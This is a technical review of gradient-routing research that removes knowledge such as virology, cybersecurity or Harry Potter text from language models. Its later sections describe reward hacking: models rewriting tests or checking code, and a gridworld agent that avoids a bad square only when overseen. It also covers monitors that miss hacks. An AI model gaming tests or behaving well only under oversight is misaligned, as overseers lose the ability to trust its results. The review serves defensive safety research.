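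L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline reached any loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio of another model is s at that model's loss, divided by s at the baseline's final loss.

As an invented example, suppose A = 10, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 10 × 10,000^(−0.1) ≈ 3.98. If another model has a loss of 4.2, which is 5.5% higher, the baseline reached that loss at step (10/4.2)^10 ≈ 5,855. The compute ratio is therefore about 0.59, which corresponds to 41% less training.

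An ideal restricted model would score at least 1 on everything it should know and 0 on everything it shouldn't. Filtered models don't get near 0 in most of these experiments, because training on general text makes a model a good deal better at predicting any other text. A filtered model's score is therefore a more useful standard for removal than 0.

### Removing alien encounters from children's stories

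The first test of GRAM used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave a module to each of the four topics that come first alphabetically: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The model had 26 million parameters, with 1,856 neurons in each core MLP and 192 in each module. They compared five versions of the model with five models trained separately on filtered data. One version had every module off, and the other four each had a single module on.

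They also tested several methods that take less compute. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to assign equal probability to every possible token on the forget data. Two others start from a model trained only on general text and fine-tune it on each domain. One adds LoRA adapters to the frozen model, and the other changes all the parameters of a separate copy. DEMix has experts for each domain but no shared MLP.

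The table gives the average compute ratios. The last column gives them after the researchers fine-tuned each model on a small sample from the topics it was supposed to lack.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
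| Separate fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM stayed within about two points of filtering on every measure. MaxEnt removed less knowledge to begin with, and fine-tuning reversed almost all of its effect. DEMix did badly because each expert had to learn basic English from only its own small share of the stories.

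A story about aliens consists mostly of the same simple sentences as any other children's story, so the removal score of 0.77 is better than it looks. The generated text shows the difference more clearly. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small, glowing alien. With the module off, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model, trained without alien stories, also produced a robot.

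Roland and colleagues then raised the number of restricted topics from four to 20 while holding their total share of the training text at 20%. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and around 0.9 on the topics kept. Removal became a little weaker, with ratios between 0.65 and 0.74, possibly because each module had less text.

### Four dual-use domains

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, program code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens for each of four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They sampled these domains three to four times as often as their share of the data implied. The scientific papers in the general text had the same format as the virology papers, so that the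 virology module would have to learn about viruses and not just the layout of papers. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP.

GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, the domains kept and the domains removed. Training it took no more compute than training one ordinary model, while training five filtered models took five times as much.

To test for hidden knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed domain, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. MaxEnt had looked effective before this test, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. This attack is much weaker than the one on the Wikipedia model, which continued until the model had relearned the biology. Roland and colleagues say they assume a limited adversary, and they expect even a filtered model to partly recover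 with more text.

Two smaller analyses support the claim that each module holds its own domain. In example sentences, switching a module off raised the loss on specialist words, such as "viral" and "latency" in a sentence about herpes, but hardly changed it on ordinary words. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance in its domain rose steadily with that number, while performance on general text stayed the same. With the multiplier at 1, the virology module brought the compute ratio on virology to about 0.98.

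### Adapters on a filtered model

At 800 million parameters, LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM on general text, on the domains kept, on the domains removed and after the fine-tuning attack. To make the comparison fair, Roland and colleagues gave each adapter as many parameters as a GRAM module and divided the same compute budget between the frozen base model and the adapters. They trained the adapters on a mix of domain text and general text.

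Most of the specialist knowledge must have been in the adapters, because the frozen model had never trained on the restricted domains and half a million tokens of fine-tuning didn't restore the missing performance. Text labeled as virology never updates the shared parameters in this method, which makes it stricter than GRAM and much simpler to explain.

Roland and colleagues also tested the effect of the added parts' structure separately from the effect of the training method. In models with 100 million parameters, they trained LoRA adapters by gradient routing and small MLPs by fine-tuning on a frozen base. Each training method gave nearly the same results with either kind of part, so the differences between GRAM and the adapter method come from when and how the parameters learn.

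Some of these differences appeared in two runs with 200-million-parameter models, using an implementation that kept the gradients of different modules strictly separate. GRAM's compute ratios were 0.99 on general text, 1.11 on the kept domain and 0.69 on the removed domains, compared with 0.94, 0.90 and 0.61 for the adapter method. GRAM therefore learned more in all three categories, including the domains it was meant to exclude. This is consistent with its core learning from half of the restricted batches, but one run of each method isn't enough to establish that as the cause.

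GRAM has a clearer advantage when a customer needs several restricted domains at once. With four modules, a developer can put together 16 different models, from one with no restricted domains to one with all four. GRAM's performance on virology was almost the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. Adding several LoRA adapters together generally made the model worse on the restricted domains and on general text. GRAM had never trained with all its modules on, and Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation of why its modules combine better.

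GRAM also did better when labels were missing, because the adapter method has to treat unlabeled virology papers as general text. When the labels are good and each user needs only one domain, the experiments give little reason to prefer gradient routing to adapters on a filtered model. Roland and colleagues point out that the experiments may also overstate how well adapters work, because the restricted domains made up only 1% of the text and LoRA can run out of capacity when it has more to learn.

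The result means that specialist knowledge can be localized in a separate set of parameters without example-dependent masks during pretraining. It is enough to train only the added parameters on the specialist text.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of general text per parameter, plus text from the restricted domains equal to 1% of that amount. At each size, they measured the models with virology kept and the other three domains removed.

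Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models stayed close to the baseline on general text and virology but fell further behind it on the domains removed from their training data. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by learning how English works, which it can do from any text. They suggest that a large model has already learned this, so more of its improvement comes from learning physics. GRAM and the LoRA adapters followed the filtered models closely throughout, except for one GRAM score on virology at 5 billion parameters that was above the trend. The researchers attribute it to a change in their training code.

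Resistance to fine-tuning also grew with model size, partly because of how the test was set up. The attack always used about half a million tokens per domain, which was more than a fifth of the domain's training text for the 50-million-parameter model but about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. An attacker who wants to restore a larger model's knowledge would presumably collect more text.

The runs with 2 and 5 billion parameters were not repeated, and even the largest model is small compared with commercial models. All the scores are based on losses. Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which every commercial model goes through, would affect the separation.

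### A removable part for every Wikipedia article

GRAM needs a module for every domain, which is impractical if any one of millions of authors might ask a developer to remove their work. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the removable parts of a model overlap. The paper calls such models NULLs.

In each block of a NULL, the MLP has a shared backbone, a set of neurons that run on every document, and a larger pool of sink neurons. Every source, such as a Wikipedia article, gets its own small selection from the pool. A random number generator makes the selection, with the source's name as its starting value, so the same name always produces the same neurons and nobody has to store a list. During training, a document runs through the backbone and its own sinks while all the other sinks are off. In code, this adds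 one multiplication to each MLP:

`x = x * mask(source_id)`

The mask switches sinks off during the forward pass, so those sinks receive no gradient. Every document still trains the shared parameters, including the backbone, the attention layers and the embeddings.

According to Ghosal and colleagues, knowledge collects in the sinks because training on other articles interferes with what the backbone learns. For example, a minor politician's birthday appears only in her own article. Each time the model trains on that article, both the backbone and the article's sinks get a signal to learn the date. Between those occasions, millions of other articles pull the backbone's weights in other directions, but only a small fraction of them change any given sink. The sinks therefore learn the date first. Once the model predicts it correctly, the backbone gets no more signal to learn it, and whatever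 trace it had picked up fades. The capital of France appears in thousands of articles, so the backbone is trained on it often enough to retain it.

This would also help explain why GRAM's core learns so little from the restricted batches that update it. A module that runs only on virology and the occasional batch of general text is subject to much less interference than the core.

### Removing one article

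Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles in seven passes. Each MLP had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, and each article used 100 of the sinks. About 75,000 articles therefore shared each sink, but two random articles had on average only 1.25 sinks in common.

They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of plausible wrong ones:

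truth ratio = P(right)^(1/n) / average of P(wrong)^(1/n)

Here n is the length of each answer, and the exponent corrects for the lower probability of longer answers. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. To remove an article, they ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own.

Facts that appear in several articles survived almost unchanged when the sinks were turned off. For facts found only in the removed article, most of the ratios fell to near zero. Some stayed high, so Ghosal and colleagues trained another model without the target articles. It could also answer the questions with high ratios, presumably by inference from related articles. The questions it couldn't answer were the ones the NULL also failed with the sinks off. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged facts from similar articles at the same rate as they removed the target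 article's facts.

To test a larger source, the researchers mixed the seven Harry Potter books into 3.8 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more cluster. Given the opening words of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the Harry Potter sinks on and about a city council with them off. Prompts optimized to extract the books' text worked no better on the model with its sinks off than on a model that had never seen the books. When fine-tuned on part of the books, the model with its sinks off relearned them at about the same rate as the model that had never seen them, whereas a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning recovered them within 10 steps.

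The separation did little harm to ordinary performance. On four standard benchmarks, the NULL averaged 56.0% and a normal Transformer 55.5%, a difference within the margin of error. When the sinks of different articles overlapped more, the model memorized less, and slightly more of each article was stored in the shared parameters.

In all the experiments, the researchers switched off the removed article's sinks but left them in the model, so someone with the weights and the article's title can switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues say a developer can remove a source permanently by setting its sinks to zero, but those neurons also serve other articles. Each deletion would zero a random 1.25% of the pool, so about 55 deletions would zero half of it. Permanent removal on request therefore looks feasible for a few sources but not for thousands, unless the pool is much larger.

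NULLs are also unsuited to removing a whole subject whose facts are spread over many sources, because the backbone retains what those sources have in common. A developer honoring a newspaper's request to remove an article would want the model to keep what it could have learned elsewhere, but a developer worried about bioweapons would not. Shilov and colleagues tried something close to an earlier version of the method on Wikipedia biology. They masked only the incoming MLP weights and let biology articles update all the attention heads and outgoing weights. The trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge was worse than with full SGTM or either filter.

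### Letting clusters decide

All these methods require the trainer to specify in advance which subjects or sources might need to be removed. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), a workshop paper from CISPA, a German research center for information security, describes a method that finds the groups automatically by clustering the training data by meaning, without labels. The researchers then divide the model's parameters into separate blocks and train a small router that uses a text's cluster to select which block gets the main update. As in gradient routing generally, all the parameters take part in the forward pass, and masks thin out the gradients in the backward pass.

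A block may hold more than one kind of knowledge, since several clusters may share it. The term "main update" also doesn't rule out smaller updates to other blocks. When someone asks the researchers to remove an example, they freeze the router and apply an existing unlearning method only to the block that the example mostly trained, rather than deleting the block.

On TOFU and MUSE, two standard benchmarks for unlearning, the resulting models kept more of their general usefulness than models unlearned in the usual way. They forgot the target data about equally well, and the remaining privacy risk was comparable. Since the removal still relies on ordinary unlearning methods, there is no particular reason to expect it to withstand retraining much better than removal by those methods alone.

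## Why unlabeled examples also settle in the chosen region

The case for gradient routing over filtering depends largely on unlabeled documents. Both methods leave these in the training text, where they can change any parameter. Yet in several gradient routing experiments, deleting the designated region also removed much of what the model would be expected to learn from the unlabeled documents. Cloud and colleagues call the effect that causes this "absorption".

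### The proposed mechanism

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and explain it by the features that the designated region learns from labeled virology papers. Some of these features are useful for virology in general, such as neurons that respond to the names of viruses. The region is also active when the model reads an unlabeled virology paper, so the same features help predict that paper and reduce the errors. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, which leaves less for the core parameters to learn. Cloud and colleagues add that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it, since unlabeled papers update the region too.

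In this account, the region reduces the error on unlabeled papers, so those papers change the whole network less. The region may also take a larger share of the remaining change. Either effect leaves less virology in the core, but the two have different consequences for how many labels a developer needs.

### A model with two weights

A toy model illustrates how much error reduction can do by itself. Suppose a network has to learn a single fact, using one weight a in the core and one weight b in the designated region. Its output is a + b. Both weights start at 0, and the network has learned the fact when its output is 1. The error is e = 1 − a − b, and each example adds ηe to every weight it is allowed to update, where η is the learning rate.

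A share p of the examples is labeled and changes only b. The rest change both weights. The average changes per example are therefore

change in a = (1 − p)ηe

change in b = ηe

The core weight always grows 1 − p times as fast as the region's weight, and learning stops when the two add up to 1. This gives

a = (1 − p)/(2 − p) and b = 1/(2 − p)

If half of the examples have labels, a ends at one third, and only that much of the fact remains after the trainer deletes b. If the trainer instead filtered out the labeled half and trained a network without a region on the rest, a would reach 1. If both weights learned from every example, each would end at one half.

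| Share of examples labeled | Core weight with routing | Core weight with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.167 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.091 | 1 |

Throughout training in this model, the core receives half of every update from an unlabeled example. It ends up with less than half of the fact only because the labeled examples have already reduced the error through b.

The comparison overstates routing's advantage in two ways. Filtering always leaves the core at 1 because the toy network never runs out of examples, whereas a real model learns less when fewer examples get past the filter. And the 0.5 at the top of the table comes from giving the region as much influence as the core. Real regions are much smaller, and deleting one that was never routed does almost nothing, as happened in the control model for the children's stories.

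### When a head start compounds

In a real network, a neuron's contribution to the output is a product of weights. In the two-unit network used earlier to explain masks, each unit contributed its incoming weight times its outgoing weight, and the slope for each weight was proportional to the other. A unit with large weights therefore learns faster than one with small weights. If both weights of a unit equal w, its contribution is w². A small step raises each weight by ηew, which raises the contribution by about 2ηew², an amount proportional to the contribution itself.

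Suppose that labeled examples have raised the region's contribution, b, to 0.1 while the core's contribution, a, is 0.01, and that every later example is unlabeled. If each contribution grows in proportion to its size, b stays ten times as large as a until they add up to 1, so the region ends at 0.909 and the core at 0.091. If both grow by equal amounts instead, each gains half of the missing 0.89, so the region ends at 0.545 and the core at 0.455.

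The difference between 0.091 and 0.455 comes from the share of each update that goes to the region, and this share depends on the head start. Error reduction can't explain the difference, because the error is the same for both weights at every moment.

A few labels might be enough if the developer needs them only to give the region a head start, but they do very little if the region only reduces errors. With 1% of the examples labeled, the first toy model leaves the core at 0.497, hardly different from 0.5. Compounding can also favor the core. If the core reaches 0.1 while the region is still at 0.01, the core ends with 0.909 of the fact. This could happen if routing begins after a model has already learned something about the subject.

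### Children's stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues tested routing with incomplete labels on their 28-million-parameter model, from which they wanted to remove stories about trees and forests. They varied the proportion of forest stories they labeled and treated the unlabeled ones like ordinary stories. They trained at least five models for each setting, each with one pass through 400,000 stories.

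The researchers compared Expand, Route, Ablate with filtering, RMU and a version of DEMix that had one expert for labeled forest stories and another for everything else. For each method, they measured how much the loss on forest stories rose. They then retrained each model on 64 forest stories and measured how much of that rise remained at the lowest loss it reached.

When every forest story had a label, filtering held up best under retraining, as expected. RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining undid most of its effect. After a correction for its general damage to the model, routing resisted retraining about as well as RMU. Applying RMU to a routed model worked better than either method alone.

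When some of the labels were missing, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than any other method, including filtering, and the loss stayed highest after the retraining. The retraining result makes it less likely that the core had learned about forests and merely lost the ability to show it. Routing also raised the loss on ordinary stories, and this increase grew with the amount of routed data.

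DEMix did worst. Deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories unless all the labels were present. The forest expert learned only from the labeled stories, while the other expert learned from all the ordinary stories and the unlabeled forest stories.

Cloud and colleagues take this as support for absorption, because DEMix never runs the forest expert on unlabeled stories, so the expert can't reduce the error on them. The comparison suggests that absorption requires a region to help predict the unlabeled text. But the DEMix experts also differ from the 64 extra neurons in size and in how much of the network they replace. A cleaner test would keep the routed network and switch off the extra neurons on unlabeled stories.

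Routing's success here also has a rival explanation. On words like "tree", the masks reversed the gradient to the original neurons, with a weight of −0.75, instead of only blocking it. Training on labeled stories could therefore undo some of what the core learned from unlabeled ones. If labeled examples in the first toy model also push a backward at 0.75 times the normal rate, a grows at a rate of 1 − 1.75p relative to b. With half of the examples labeled, a ends at 0.111 instead of 0.333. The core learns much less even though the region takes no extra share of the unlabeled updates.

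### Twenty words about viruses

Labels can also cover only part of a subject. In a larger experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus about half of a collection of hazardous biology texts that accompanies the WMDP benchmark. They labeled only 20 tokens, including "COVID", "RNA", "genome", "influenza" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The reversed gradients were negligible, with a mask weight of −0.00000005.

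Deleting the neurons at first raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology texts for 20 steps and recorded the lowest losses. The loss on biology was still 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 for web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation lowered the biology figure only slightly, to 0.171.

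So the model had also become worse at predicting the words around the labeled ones. This fits absorption, but the repair makes the result hard to interpret. A badly damaged model repaired with web text would probably recover better on web text than on biology papers, even if its knowledge of biology had never been concentrated anywhere. Cloud and colleagues report no control in which they delete the same number of neurons from an unrouted model and repair it the same way.

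### Spanish in an English model

Shilov and colleagues studied missing labels using texts whose correct labels they knew. They used Claude 3 Haiku, a language model, to translate English children's stories into Spanish, and then trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens in both languages. They aimed to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each block for Spanish, but let text in both languages update the embeddings, because Spanish has many tokens of its own. They moved a random share of the Spanish text into the unlabeled data, which also contained most of the English.

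Filtering deteriorated quickly, because the model learned a good deal from even a small amount of Spanish that slipped past the filter. SGTM deteriorated much more slowly, and its Spanish loss was higher than filtering's whenever any labels were missing. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the SGTM model ended almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never trained on it. Its English loss was about what a model trained on 99% filtered data had reached after four fifths of its training. SGTM also did better in both languages than the older method of masking activations.

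The researchers then had the imaginary classifier mislabel some English as Spanish as well as miss some Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at most combinations of error rates, especially when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering matched it only when the classifier caught all the Spanish. SGTM usually had a higher loss on English than filtering, especially when the classifier was good, so developers with accurate labels have less reason to choose routing over filtering.

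### How much Spanish leaks into the core

To measure how much the core learned from the unlabeled Spanish, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus different amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve that converts any loss on Spanish into the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach it. They define leakage as

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabeled Spanish tokens

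In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the deletion, the SGTM model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, since an ordinary model learns from every token that the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled.

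Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models with 8 million parameters or more, keeping the region at one head and 64 neurons per block. Larger models had less leakage at every rate of missing labels. They conclude that localization seems to get stronger with scale, although they describe all these models as small.

The larger models also trained on more text, which is another possible explanation for the trend. In the first toy model, with 80% of the examples labeled, the core ends at 0.167 however long training lasts. At a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary network with a single weight reaches 0.167 after about 18 examples. Leakage is therefore 0.018 with 1,000 unlabeled examples and about 0.002 with 8,000, although the core ends at the same value in both cases. The effect should be weaker in real models, which have many facts to learn and never finish, but a falling ratio doesn't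 by itself show that the core learns less.

The absolute number may be a better guide to risk than the fraction of the missed text it represents. Shilov and colleagues argue that filtering becomes riskier as models grow, citing evidence that a roughly constant number of malicious documents is enough to influence a model of any size. By the same reasoning, a developer needs to know whether the equivalent of 965,000 tokens is enough to teach a model something dangerous.

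The measurement may also understate the leak, because the researchers simplified the comparison across model sizes by skipping their usual correction of each model's token scores. If the deletion made Spanish words extremely improbable, the Spanish loss would be high even if the core retained some ability to predict Spanish. Retraining would help settle this, but the relearning test described earlier used the Wikipedia model.

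### Which parameters the Spanish text changes

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients themselves. They took a bilingual SGTM model, ran test stories through it with every part switched on and no masks, and computed the relative gradient norm

|∇θ| / |θ|

separately for the region and the core. This is the length of the gradient divided by the length of the parameter vector, so it allows for the core's much greater size.

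Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the region than in the core, and English stories did the opposite. The region also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. Shilov and colleagues take this to confirm that unlabeled text on a subject mainly updates the region once labeled text has trained it.

The evidence is weaker for the core, which matters more because the developer keeps it. Spanish produced gradients in the core nearly as large as those from English. Shilov and colleagues point out that this seems to conflict with how little Spanish the core learned, and suggest that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size. For example, a Spanish story might change the core in ways that help it work with the region but are useless without the region.

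They also made these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels. Masks had kept all the Spanish out of the core, apart from the embeddings, so it isn't surprising that Spanish stories mostly involved the region by the end. Absorption is a claim about what happens during training when some labels are missing, so testing it would require repeating the measurements throughout such a run to see whether the region's share grows.

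### Half the labels in GRAM

Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from their general training text and from their text on viruses, cyberattacks, nuclear physics and Lisp. For this test they used models with 400 million parameters and ran each method three times. On unlabeled batches, GRAM ran the core and all four modules and updated every parameter. Filtering and the LoRA adapter method treated unlabeled text as general text.

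The scores below are compute ratios for models with every restricted domain removed.

| Method, with half of the labels missing | General text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The gap of 25 points on the removed domains is the clearest advantage that gradient routing has over adapters in these experiments.

GRAM needed a different design to do this well. Roland and colleagues cut each module from 10% of the width of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%, and reduced the core to 95%, so that all the parts together were as wide as the baseline. They don't explain why smaller modules work better. One possible reason is that all the modules now learn from half of the general text, so deleting a large module would remove more general knowledge.

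Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption, but they call this a hypothesis and say they don't know whether it would hold up under direct investigation. A score of 0.60 before any fine-tuning could also mean that the core learned virology in a form that works only when the virology module is on. The high score on general text shows that the core doesn't depend on the modules for everything, but it could still depend on them for virology.

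### Documents missing for a reason

In all three experiments with missing labels, the researchers chose at random which labels to leave out. The unlabeled forest stories were therefore just like the labeled ones, so features learned from one group would fit the other. Spanish is an especially easy case because almost any word reveals the language.

Absorption is likely to be weakest on the documents that a real classifier misses, which are the ones developers would rely on it to handle. The classifier may miss a virology paper because it uses old terminology, or a forum post because it describes the same procedure in slang, and features that the region learned from standard papers may fit these documents poorly. If the features cover 30% of what a missed document contains, the network still has to learn the other 70%, and on the equal-increments model half of that goes to the core.

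The Wikipedia experiment is closer to this situation because its labels came from a real classifier. SGTM did well there, but nobody knows how much biology the unlabeled articles contained, so nobody can say what fraction of it the region absorbed.

### Separating absorption from error reduction

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, which trains adapters on a frozen model, treats the two effects as separate mechanisms. It uses "inoculation" to mean that updates get smaller, and "absorption" to mean that a smaller share of each update goes to the part the developer keeps. It also adds a third mechanism that applies only to reinforcement learning. The paper describes its evidence for absorption as weak. In exploratory experiments on small problems, gradient norms didn't separate strongly between the two adapters, although they had for Spanish. This may be because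 the frozen model already had most of the useful features, so the adapter for unwanted behavior had less of a head start.

The same work includes an experiment in which the removable adapter is trained first and then frozen. A frozen adapter can reduce errors but can't take any share of later updates. Routing did better in the one experiment that compared them, with a single training run for each method. This suggests that error reduction by a fixed part doesn't fully explain the result, but it doesn't show that a head start compounds. In the toy model with b frozen at 0.1, the core learns the rest and ends at 0.9. If b instead learns in increments equal to the core's, the core ends at 0.455. Any removable part that keeps learning will leave less for the core to learn than a frozen one, whether or not its head start compounds.

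A better control would be a second spare region, the same size as the first, that starts at the same time but never receives any labeled text. Because both regions would be in the same network, they would be trained on the same unlabeled Spanish story with the same error. They should learn from that story about equally fast if the labeled text only reduces errors, but the routed region should learn faster, and by a growing margin, if absorption occurs in the stricter sense.

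To test whether the core learns less for the same error, one could let an unlabeled Spanish story update only the core, delete the region, and measure how much the model's loss falls on other Spanish stories. One would then compare this fall with the one in an unrouted model that predicts Spanish equally well. This test would be more direct than measuring gradient norms, which would be a poor measure given how the core behaved in the bilingual model. Retraining the finished model would then show whether any Spanish had remained hidden in the core.

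At least one experiment suggests that specialization doesn't always sustain itself. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent with two expert modules to move around a grid, and routed each labeled episode to the expert for the kind of square the agent had reached. In the full version, a gating network also learned which expert to use. When they replaced the gate with an equal mixture of the two experts, routing made the experts specialize somewhat early in training, but on average the specialization faded later.

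## Confining unwanted behaviors during reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write code that passes certain tests may rewrite the tests instead.

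Developers can add a monitor, a program or another model that flags apparent hacks, and then penalize or discard the flagged attempts. But if the monitor misses some kinds of hacks, a penalty can make those the easiest remaining way to score well. With gradient routing, the trainer can instead reward flagged attempts as usual but let only a removable part of the network learn from them. Removing that part is meant to remove the model's tendency to hack rather than its ability to, since any model that can write honest tests can also write rigged ones.

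### An agent with two experts

Cloud and colleagues tried this in 2024 with their gridworld agent, which moved around a five-by-five grid. An episode ended when the agent stepped on one of two special squares, DIAMOND or GHOST, or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted the agent to go to DIAMOND and avoid GHOST, but they simulated a trainer who often couldn't tell the two apart. At the start of each episode, each of these squares had a fixed probability of being under oversight. If the agent reached a square under oversight, the trainer learned which square it was. If the square wasn't under oversight, the trainer learned only that the agent had reached one of the two.

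The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only where the trainer could check. The researchers compared three ways of training it:

| What the trainer knows | Naive training | Filtering | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reached DIAMOND | Reward 1 | Reward 1 | Reward 1, only the DIAMOND expert learns |
| The agent reached GHOST | Reward −1 | Reward −1 | Reward 1, only the GHOST expert learns |
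| The agent reached one of the two | Reward 1 | Episode discarded | Reward 1, both experts learn |
| The agent reached neither | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward 0, both experts learn |

With naive training, the agent avoided GHOST when it was under oversight, but went there when it was not under oversight and was closer than DIAMOND. This strategy was close to optimal for the reward the agent received. With filtering, the agent failed to learn the direct route to DIAMOND when the oversight level was below 40%, no matter how long it trained.

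The routed agent's gate looks at the grid and outputs a number Γ between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its move from the mixture

Γ · (output of the DIAMOND expert) + (1 − Γ) · (output of the GHOST expert)

After a labeled episode, a separate term in the loss trained the gate to favor the expert that matched the square. At the end of training, the researchers fixed Γ at 1, which switched off the GHOST expert.

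The routed agent learned something useful even at an oversight level of 1%. At 5%, it did about as well as the agents from the other two methods did at 30%. The researchers also trained an agent with a form of filtering that no real trainer could use. It revealed the final square of every episode but kept only a random 10% of the episodes. Early in training, the agent trained this way needed three to four times as many steps to match the routed agent at 10% oversight, but it eventually overtook the routed agent. The routed agent almost never headed for GHOST, but it walked onto GHOST when GHOST lay on the shortest path to DIAMOND.

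Cloud and colleagues call the setting simplistic and narrow. The agent has only two goals, one good and one bad, which are about equally hard to reach, and the trainer gets labeled examples of both. The method also works only if the agent still behaves coherently after the ablation, which is not true in general. Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions to be easier to localize than capabilities, because two dispositions can use the same skills. But after a disposition is removed, the rest of the network has to handle situations that the deleted part used to handle, without having been trained for them. Further training could fix that, but it could also bring back the unwanted disposition.

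### How GRAFT works

GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), which Ward, Hu and colleagues describe in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applies the same idea to language models. It addresses this problem by training the model partly in the form the developer will deploy. They freeze a pretrained model and add two adapters of equal size, each consisting of a few extra neurons beside every MLP. The developer will keep one, called the retain adapter. The other is called the forget adapter. The outgoing weights of both start at zero, so the adapters don't affect the model's output at first.

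Each training step then goes as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model attempts a batch of tasks, and the environment scores the attempts. The monitor has no influence on these scores.
2. The monitor flags some of the attempts. The unflagged ones update both adapters. The flagged ones update only the forget adapter, with a gradient twice the normal size.
3. With the forget adapter off, the model attempts some tasks from an "anchor" environment, ideally one that offers no way to hack. These attempts update only the retain adapter.

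After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling makes up for the blocked update to the retain adapter. Without it, the model would learn flagged behaviors more slowly than unflagged ones, as if the monitor had lowered their reward. The usual optimizer, Adam, would undo part of this correction, because it rescales each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient. Ward, Hu and colleagues therefore compute this typical size as if there were no routing.

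Ward, Hu and colleagues also change how the algorithm scores attempts. The standard method scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward for several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a puzzle. Two flagged hacks and an honest solution each get a reward of 1, and a failure gets 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution scores +0.25 and the failure −0.75. Only these two attempts update the retain adapter, and together they discourage more than they encourage. The modified method averages only the unflagged attempts' rewards. That average is 0.5 here, so the honest solution scores +0.5 and the failure −0.5.

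Ward, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA adapters localized behavior less well than extra neurons, though the choice of adapter had made little difference in GRAM. They suspect this is because two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W add up. If each adapter could be any matrix, the layer would compute with W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and the slopes for Δ₁ and Δ₂ would be identical on every example, so each unflagged attempt would change both adapters in the same way. Extra neurons have their own activations, so they can learn different things from the same attempt.

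### An arithmetic game with three ways to cheat

The main experiment uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and a number game called Countdown. In a typical puzzle, the model has to reach 98 using 44, 19 and 35 once each. The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the code that checks the answer, and has to return both. It gets the full reward if its answer passes the returned version of the checking code.

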